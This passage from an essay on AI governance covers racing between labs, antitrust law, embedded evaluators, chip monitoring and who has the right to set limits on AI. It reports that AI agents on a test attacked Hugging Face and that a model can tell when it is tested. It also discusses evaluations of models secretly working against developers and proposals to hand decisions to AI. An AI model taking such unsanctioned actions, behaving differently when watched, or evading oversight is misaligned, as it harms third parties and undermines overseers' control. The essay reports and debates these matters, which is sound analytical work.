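Steering also can't replace limits when the AI itself misuses an ability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a test that OpenAI had set, so checking customers or filtering their requests would not have stopped them. A developer that can't yet trust its agents has to contain them securely or avoid making them so capable. Containment might be enough at a careful company, but a less careful competitor could still build agents with the same abilities.

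## Whether rival companies and countries can hold back together

When a company slows down to make its AI safer, the result depends on what its rivals do. If they slow down too, everyone gains time for safety work. If they don't, the company loses customers and researchers, and a less careful rival may build a dangerous system anyway. The case for restraint therefore depends on others holding back as well. Two simple games from game theory help to work out when they would.

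### Two games with one number changed

Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, compares the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and serve longer than if both had stayed quiet. Basu argues that AI companies acting alone and in their own interest could likewise produce the worst outcome for everyone.

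Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, think this is the wrong game. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they prefer the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith that the others will stay.

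The scores below are made up, but they show how little separates the two games.

| What a company gets | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies pace | 4 | 4 |
| It races while its rival paces | 5 | 3 |
| Both companies race | 2 | 2 |
| It paces while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that races scores 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races, so it should race either way. Promises don't help, because a company that fully believed its rival's promise to hold back would still gain by breaking its own.

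In the stag hunt, a company does best by copying its rival, so it needs to know what the rival will do. If p is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better when

4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3

A company should therefore pace if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Having more rivals makes this harder, because pacing fails if even one of them doesn't join in. A company with four rivals has to be two-thirds sure that all of them will pace. If the rivals decide independently, the company has to be about 90 percent sure of each one.

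The prisoner's dilemma is less hopeless when the players meet repeatedly. Suppose the companies choose every month, and a company that catches its rival racing will race from then on. A cheat gains 1 point a month until its rival notices, then loses 2 points a month. If δ is the chance that the contest is still open a month later, and inspectors take n months to catch the cheat, pacing is the better choice when

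δⁿ ≥ 1/3

If each month brings a 10 percent chance that someone pulls too far ahead to catch (δ = 0.9), inspectors have about ten months, but if the chance is 40 percent, they have about two. Inspections therefore have to get faster as AI research speeds up.

### Which game the companies are in

Whether rivals can hold back together depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose a company scores 5 if it races and wins while its rival holds back, and 4 if both hold back. If racing also brings a 40 percent chance of a disaster that leaves the winner with nothing, racing alone is worth only 3 on average. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, in which each company does better to hold back if the other does. With these scores, the change happens at a risk of 20 percent. One executive may therefore see a prisoner's dilemma where another, who thinks the danger is greater,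 sees a stag hunt.

Amodei argues that companies would keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown, which fits the stag hunt. Thomas quotes Zuckerberg as saying that labs that neglect alignment "will fall behind". If he is right, even a selfish company would be careful whatever its rivals did, at least about failures that customers notice, so his view fits neither game.

The companies' behavior can't settle the question, because a company in a stag hunt will also race if it doubts that the others will hold back. Rodriguez points out that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A company that sincerely wanted everyone to be careful might write that rule, and so might one that wanted an excuse to be less careful. Anthropic's record is just as ambiguous. METR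 reviewed Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

The stag hunt probably fits better among companies whose leaders really fear a disaster. But the rewards for racing arrive quickly, especially for a company about to sell shares to the public, while the danger is uncertain and shared with everyone. David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

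Governments can change the scores by fining companies that race. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf objects that those supervisors matter only because serious government penalties back them up. The scores in the prisoner's dilemma support Karpf. A fine of 1.5 points reduces the rewards for racing from 5 and 2 to 3.5 and 0.5. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which a company should pace if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A fine of more than 2 points makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fines have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

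### The antitrust obstacle

Without a law that sets those fines, companies would have to make a deal among themselves, and the deal might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and limits on output, without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A court might well see a deal to slow AI development as a limit on output, and if the deal had no other purpose, the firm doubts that any safety argument would make it legal.

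In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on members competing for jobs on price by telling the Supreme Court that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled that nobody may defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests that AI companies would have a stronger case in court if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable. Joint research would be useful, but the companies would still not be coordinating how fast they develop AI.

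Amodei's September essay suggested in a footnote that the government could mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded within days that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), whose title quotes Ferguson, reports that the companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, either before his response or soon after it.

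Other officials were friendlier but offered little more. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. The same reasoning could cover a warning about a new way for agents to escape a test, but it doesn't obviously cover an agreement to wait 90 days before training the next model, the kind of agreement pacing requires.

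On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Several executives have said they agree with an essay, but that is weak evidence of a contract to restrict output, and METR's finding that Anthropic sped up weakens the case further. Even a failed lawsuit can be expensive, though, and this one gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown at all.

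*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how antitrust law should treat cooperation among AI developers. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Another expert wanted neither an exemption nor guidance, and argued that AI developers had already shown they needed regulation.

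Regulation would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. Amodei prefers it because a law would also bind companies that don't want to cooperate. His critics are just as suspicious of regulation. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls his plan a classic way to raise rivals' costs, because rules that Anthropic has already accepted would burden competitors that haven't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that rules that are expensive to follow would keep new companies out of the industry.

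They are right that established companies could profit, and slower progress would also let the leaders earn more from each model before a competitor overtakes it. But the danger could still be real, and lawmakers can reduce the advantage by applying the rules only to the largest developers. A start-up with a thousand chips would then not have to pay for evaluators. A company like Meta, which is large but trying to catch up, would still have a fair complaint.

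### What the evaluators can see

Any deal also needs someone to check it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying pacing commitments, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating what these outsiders could publish. Both companies had promised evaluators editorial independence in September, but people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said the companies were asking for strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denies seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies were worried that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

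The terms they settled on differ a good deal. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four groups a month later.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
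| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to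 publish.

OpenAI has more control over its assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they may talk to. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unflattering.

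In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious gap for pacing, because an evaluator might learn a great deal about a model's hidden aims and still not know whether the company had started training the next model early.

METR's separate review of Anthropic came closer to measuring pace than the embedded programme did. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. METR was still able to report that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted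 that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He has a point, and it applies to any agreement on pacing, because the best evidence that a company is keeping to a limit may also be the most useful to a competitor who wants to break it.

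Evaluators' financial ties are another difficulty. METR takes donations but accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of business tie. The American Conservative objects that METR has received part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

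Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if AI companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. American readers may decide that METR is honest anyway, but officials in Beijing have less reason to. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly as a witness that every side would find credible. Whoever the witness is, Chinese officials would also have to believe that Washington couldn't order it to stay quiet, and Americans would want the same assurance that Beijing couldn't silence inspectors in China.

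### Counting chips

Governments that don't trust each other's evaluators might still trust measurements of hardware. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the H100, an Nvidia chip, as its unit. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. A run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations would therefore take about a month on 1,000 H100s and about five years on 16, which is why the treaty can leave groups of 16 or fewer unmonitored.

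A thousand such chips use about 1.4 megawatts including cooling, roughly as much as a large office building, so a satellite is unlikely to spot them. A run of 10^27 operations would need 100,000 chips for more than nine months and about 140 megawatts, and the power lines and cooling equipment would be hard to hide. Satellite monitoring can therefore help enforce a high limit on computing but not a low one.

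To enforce a strict limit, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could begin with those factories' sales records and follow each chip to a data centre. They could still miss smuggled chips and chips from a factory they can't visit.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the snapshots matched. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a company secretly used 10 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of those chips. If it used only 1 percent, inspectors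 would need to check about 300 for a similar chance.

Monitoring chips can verify a cap on compute, but verifying the pace of progress also requires someone inside the company. In its work at Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the company's acceleration, and attributed very roughly 80 percent of it to AI helping with the research. An inspector who only counted chips would have missed the acceleration.

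### Washington, Beijing and London

No government can fine the United States or China for racing, so the scores matter more between countries than between companies. Landemore and Tang consider the race between countries a stag hunt too, with the companies' race nested inside it. American companies and officials argue against binding rules mainly by saying that China would win, so an agreement with China would also remove the best excuse for racing at home.

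President Trump answered Amodei's call with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). Taken literally, this describes a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize for being the only one to race. Trump also said that the United States already had guardrails and that casting doubt on AI would help China.

Beijing had its own reasons to object. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The accusation is close to what Amodei wrote in his essay, where he promises American readers that pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". A slowdown that preserves the current ranking is more attractive to the leader than to its rivals. If mutual pacing were worth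 4 to the United States but only 1 to China, China would do better when both raced, and no inspection could make pacing worthwhile for China. The United States would have to offer more, such as access to chips or to the medical benefits of its best models.

Basu thinks that the United States should seek a global agreement, but that it has no reason to race at full speed even if China refuses. He observes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when it had a monopoly on them, and that restraint came after other countries had them too. In terms of the games' payoffs, he is claiming that a country that paces alone gets more than 0. If it got more than 2, pacing would be the better response to a rival that races. The nuclear example only weakly supports this claim. The United States dropped no more atomic bombs in war after 1945, although its monopoly lasted until 1949, and the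 later standoff nearly led to war more than once. A lead in self-improving AI might also be harder to catch up with than a lead in bombs.

The U.S. and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel wouldn't let either country verify that the other had slowed down, but it could stop one from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack.

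Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, but their countries could keep every commitment described after the talks and still race to build more capable AI. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

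Britain wants to bring in more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The prime minister's office says the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a reasonable place to start because it includes both the United States and China. None of these measures would limit how fast AI develops, but common rules on disclosure and independent checks could later help governments verify a limit.

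### Asilomar and the Biological Weapons Convention

Biologists have held back together before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence accumulated that the work was safer than people had feared.

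These scientists lost little by waiting, because the pause lasted about seven months and almost nobody was making much money from genetic engineering yet. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public funders, who could later withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Berg wrote in 2008 that such agreements come too late once company scientists dominate a field, as they do in AI.

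The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, was more ambitious. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but included no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

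The lack of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat for many years and left Soviet scientists free to believe that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had assumed there was a secret American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. For someone in his position, at least, the problem was partly a stag hunt, and the visit gave him assurance about the other side that the treaty had not provided.

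AI developers would find it harder to hide their largest facilities than the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat did, but rivals would have much less time to catch them. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that the system wouldn't catch cheats and would expose biological defence work and companies' trade secrets.

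## What could give anyone the right to decide

Somebody has to set a limit on AI before inspectors can check whether companies and countries are keeping to it. A company, a president or a world assembly might choose a sensible limit, but that wouldn't show that they had the right to choose it for everyone else.

A decision is good if it turns out well, or at least made sense given what people knew, and legitimate if whoever made it had the right to. Suppose an engineer secretly sabotages a data centre and stops a training run that would have ended in catastrophe. Everyone is better off, but nobody gave the engineer that authority, and few people would want every engineer with a similar hunch to act on it. Now suppose a freely elected parliament bans AI from hospitals after a fair debate, and thousands of patients die of illnesses an AI would have spotted. The decision is terrible, but the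 parliament was entitled to make it, and its opponents should try to win the next vote.

People in the AI dispute cite six possible grounds for the right to decide: owning the technology, understanding it best, having the consent of those it endangers, being affected by it, governing a territory, and being an AI with better judgement than any human.

### Ownership

A company that has bought its chips and hired willing staff might claim the right to decide what it builds, just as a baker has the right to decide what to bake. The best-known philosophical basis for this is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which starts from the idea that no person or group may violate an individual's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that these rights exist before any government and limit what governments may do.

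But bread doesn't endanger the neighbours. Nozick admitted that risk was a serious problem for his view. He could hardly imagine a principled way to decide how small a chance of killing someone would be acceptable if stealing even a penny from them violates their rights. He considered three policies for a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person compensates anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

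A company can't compensate victims after a disaster that kills them or bankrupts the company. Paying everyone in advance would work only for very small risks. Suppose a fair payment is $1 per person for each one-in-a-million chance of death. A training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would then cost $8 billion, which a large company could pay. At a 1 percent chance, the bill would be $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year.

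A defender of the companies can reply that everyone endangers others, for example by driving, and that a society without such risks would have very little freedom. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death, because each would gain the same freedom in return. But most people don't build frontier AI. Nozick thought that people who forbade an epileptic to drive should compensate the driver, since almost everyone drives, but that they would owe nothing to a factory owner they stopped from using a very dangerous process. He also saw that somebody has to decide which risky activities, such as mining or running trains, are valuable enough to allow, and that without a central authority nobody has the right to. Ownership therefore gives companies a good claim to control their ordinary products, but even under Nozick's reasoning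 they aren't entitled to judge their most dangerous ones themselves.

### Expert knowledge

The philosopher David Estlund argues that expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule, and he calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If being right were enough, Catholics would have a right to rule if Catholicism were true. AI researchers understand frontier models better than voters or ministers do, but on this view that doesn't entitle them to decide.

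Estlund thinks that rulers need a justification that people can accept from a wide range of reasonable viewpoints, including some mistaken ones. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), he applies this test to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He accepts that education helps people govern well, but educated people might also share some trait that makes them govern worse. A government could correct for known differences by choosing a group of educated voters with the same mix of race, class and gender as the population, but someone could still reasonably suspect a bias that nobody had thought to test for.

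This objection is easy to make against AI researchers. Many own shares in their employers, and a government could exclude those who do from the decision. It would be much harder to rule out that people who choose to build powerful AI are unusually comfortable with its risks.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities also boss people around, often without knowing better. In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan discusses the philosopher Jason Brennan's answer that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others even if competence doesn't entitle anyone to it. Mulligan goes further in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, arguing that Estlund's objections would rule out democracy too.

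Estlund concedes part of this. His argument also rules out any defence of equal votes that relies on some group's special insight, so defenders of equality would need another reason, such as fairness. Fairness seems a better reason to give the losing side, because people can accept losing a fair vote without accepting that they are inferior. He objects only to experts ruling. An elected government can take their advice on almost everything and still be able to dismiss them.

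### Consent to risk

A surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that will probably help. By the same reasoning, a company would need permission from everyone its AI might kill. Smith (2024) writes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but run into well-known puzzles when they try to say what the right involves.

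Requiring everyone's consent gives everyone a veto. If only one person in a million refused, 8,000 people could each stop the project. Contractualists, who judge actions by whether people could justify them to one another, avoid this by asking what people could reasonably reject rather than what they have agreed to. In a passage reproduced in the forum discussion *Risks and impositions*, T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, considers a rule that would allow risky projects if those running them take enough care. He notes that people who get hurt anyway have an obvious reason to reject the rule, but people who would benefit from the projects may have a good reason to reject a stricter one.

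Contractualists compare these objections one person at a time, so many small benefits to different people can't add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. They disagree about what to compare when nobody knows who will be hurt. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains this with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg in each child. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die.

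Scanlon originally judged objections by the outcome ("ex post"). Some child will almost certainly die from the riskier vaccine, and that child's objection is stronger than any objection to a paralysed leg, so he would have chosen the safer one. Frick judges by each child's prospects beforehand ("ex ante"). If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child and the safer one 8. Doctors who chose the riskier vaccine could tell each family that they had done what was best for that child. Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick.

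Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate boxes who will either kill the one in the weakest box or permanently but mildly injure the other 25. If the boxes are transparent, contractualists should choose the injuries. If they are opaque, nobody can tell who is in the weakest box, so each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being killed. On a scale where death scores 0, mild injury 9.5 and full health 10, the killing gives each hostage an expected score of about 9.62 and the injuries about 9.52, so the killing is the better option under Frick's method. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make it acceptable to let someone die.

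Like Frick's argument, Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery relies on people's prospects before the risk is taken. It might justify the gamble to everyone if everyone's prospects improved, but a healthy 20-year-old has much more to lose than someone who is 85 and very ill. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that a shared risk can't be split into identical individual gambles when people face different odds. Even if there were a single right answer about what people could reasonably reject, a company that worked it out alone would still be judging its own case.

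### A say for everyone affected

If people have a claim to take part in decisions that affect them, the whole world should have a say in frontier AI. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin explains why voting has usually stopped at national borders. People who live near each other tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty than people who live far apart. He thinks these dealings are what matter morally, and that distance was only a rough measure of them. Now that a government's choices can strongly affect people on another continent, he would let those people vote on them.

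The usual objection is that being affected by a decision can't always be enough to give someone a say in it. Nozick's example is a woman who receives four marriage proposals. Her answer will deeply affect all four men, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, replies by limiting what people vote on rather than who votes. He argues that in an ideal world anyone could have a vote, but some matters would still be outside democratic control. The woman's marriage is a private matter, unlike a training run that might kill strangers.

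Goodin proposes a higher level of government with limited powers, which would handle only what lower levels can't or won't handle well. Everyone it affected could have one equal vote because it would deal with many issues, and people with little at stake in one would have more at stake in another. A world body that dealt only with AI would lack this balance. Someone whose job and health both depended on AI would have the same vote as someone with little at stake. Goodin considers giving more votes to people with more at stake, but warns that they would exaggerate their stakes if they were asked to report them.

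Angell and Huseby discuss another option in *The All Affected Principle*. Everyone would get the same total voting power and choose how to spread it across decisions. A person with 100 points could put 90 toward AI, leaving only 10 for trade and climate policy. This would discourage exaggeration, but it needs a body that decides more than one kind of question.

### The authority of states

Governments have a practical advantage over a world electorate, since they already exist and can enforce their decisions. Goodin also defends them on principle. He argues that neighbours have so many disputes and opportunities to cooperate that handling them under standing rules takes much less effort than bargaining over each one. They therefore benefit from a common authority, and if they believe in democracy, they should all have a vote in it.

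This argument is weakest for the kind of AI that people worry about most, because the effects of such AI would cross borders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that states will demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and that the most powerful systems will probably be developed for states that want more international influence. Even a fully democratic government can decide that foreigners' lives aren't its responsibility.

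Supporters of state authority can answer that governments make treaties, and that a treaty represents more people than any company's board does. That is true when the governments represent their own people and the countries at risk take part in the negotiations. Goodin would still leave local matters to local voters. A national government has a strong claim to decide whether its schools use AI tutors, but a weak claim to decide alone that a company may build something that could kill people in other countries.

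### A farmer and a patient

A farmer in Malawi, which has no frontier AI company, could die if an American or Chinese system causes a global disaster, but she can't vote in American elections or influence the Chinese government. Fried's exchange of risks doesn't help her, because she isn't building anything that endangers Californians in return. Experts might make a good decision on her behalf, but she couldn't dismiss them if they didn't. Her government could object, though it has little to bargain with. Companies could compensate her country with cheap access to AI-designed medicines. That would be fairer than offering nothing, but she still wouldn't have a choice.

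Goodin's principle would give her a vote, though only one among billions. If consent were the test, she would have far more power, because she could refuse.

The second case is a patient with motor neurone disease, which usually kills within two to five years of the first symptoms. Suppose faster AI progress might produce a treatment in time. A government that slows AI down also puts her life at risk, and she hasn't agreed to that, just as the farmer hasn't agreed to a race. If each has a veto, the farmer can block fast development and the patient can block slow development. AI has to develop at some speed, so consent alone can't settle the speed.

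One possible answer is that the farmer would suffer a harm, while the patient would only miss a benefit. Most people think it is worse to poison someone than to fail to rescue them. But a government that restrains AI also stops other people who are trying to rescue the patient. Its best defence is that nobody is entitled to a rescue that seriously endangers strangers. That is convincing if the danger is large, but much less so if the danger is tiny and the treatment is likely to work.

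Contractualism doesn't resolve the conflict either. Suppose faster progress would raise the patient's overall chance of survival by 10 percentage points and everyone else's risk of death by 1 point. If we compare people's prospects before the decision, the patient has the strongest individual objection, so her claim would prevail over those of 8 billion people, even though the extra risk would cause 80 million deaths on average. If we compare outcomes instead, someone who dies could object whichever way the decision goes, so the objections are tied. Deciding the case seems to require counting the people on each side, which contractualists like Scanlon wanted to avoid.

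The farmer and the patient would have to accept a procedure that might decide against them. The size of the risk and the harm from delay would still matter to the decision, but neither person could reasonably be expected to trust an AI company's estimates of them.

### Handing decisions to AI

Perhaps a wise enough AI could weigh the farmer's and the patient's claims better than any human institution. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), which a pseudonymous blogger wrote during a stay at the research group Forethought, argues that AI could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution didn't design humans to be good, whereas developers can try to make an AI compassionate and honest. A very capable AI might also answer difficult questions that people get wrong, and respond to threats that develop too fast for any committee to handle.

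The essay proposes handing power to AIs only after they have shown that they aren't secretly scheming, that they are good at moral philosophy, and that their preferences are consistent but open to revision. Before making most decisions, they would also need to be far more intelligent than people and to have done well with lower-stakes decisions, such as those involved in running a company.

Estlund's question applies to an AI as much as to a professor. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people might not believe an AI's surprising moral conclusions, or might not act on them, and treats this as a reason to let the AI decide. By Estlund's standard, reasonable disbelief is a reason to deny the AI authority. Undetected bias is also a more serious worry with AI than with educated voters, because thousands of copies of a model can share the same flaw, and a model like Astra can often detect when it is being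 tested.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that voters in a representative democracy already hand decisions over to politicians, though voters can remove those politicians. The essay also suggests giving political rights to AIs that have welfare of their own, which would fit the principle that everyone affected should have a say. If such minds exist, excluding them would be unjust. But if each copy of an AI had a vote, anyone who could run 9 billion copies could outvote all of humanity.

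By late 2026 critics were using the term "handoverism" for the plan or expectation that AI will take over major decisions. Axios reported that executives at rival companies were criticising the view, which they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent AI. In a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei called it absurd to attribute this view to him. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have always promised faster and better decisions, and wrote that "we should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency". He wants AI to carry out more complete tasks, such as designing a cancer drug, but doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

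Jan Leike of Anthropic also rejected the claim that AI researchers silently agree on a handover. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, with trustworthy systems kept ahead of untrustworthy ones. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, was less reassuring, saying "it is easy to be against handoff in principle". In roon's view, the organisations that succeeded have been those that gave more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goals.

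Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's denial matches his public record. The closest thing to an exception he found was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which he doubts had full company approval. He complains that the companies have no worked-out alternative, which he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". He argues that their leaders know people don't want a handover, so they talk about democracy and hope to work out the rest later with help from wiser AI. The only alternative he considers better is not to build superintelligence.

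He is a little unfair to Barak, who has described what staying in control would involve, including a cap on progress that Barak doesn't know how to set. But Amodei's statement mostly explains who should decide, not how people could go on deciding once AI was much better than them at nearly everything. Mowshowitz identifies that as the hard part in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust, which helps explain why the two sides talk past each other. People hand over decisions when AI acts on its own, or when a human officially approves its actions but in practice does whatever it recommends. They hand over trust when they rely on AI not to betray them even though it could. A company could keep a person in charge of every important decision and still hand over trust if nobody could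 check the AI's research or stop it from sabotaging the company. Amodei rejects handing government over to AI. Whether Anthropic can avoid handing over trust depends on how well its staff can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

### Whether a permanent transfer could be legitimate

Suppose a large majority of the world voted, after years of debate, to give an AI permanent authority over major decisions. *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund, 2019) discusses a version of this old puzzle about whether democracy is still required if voters would decide against it.

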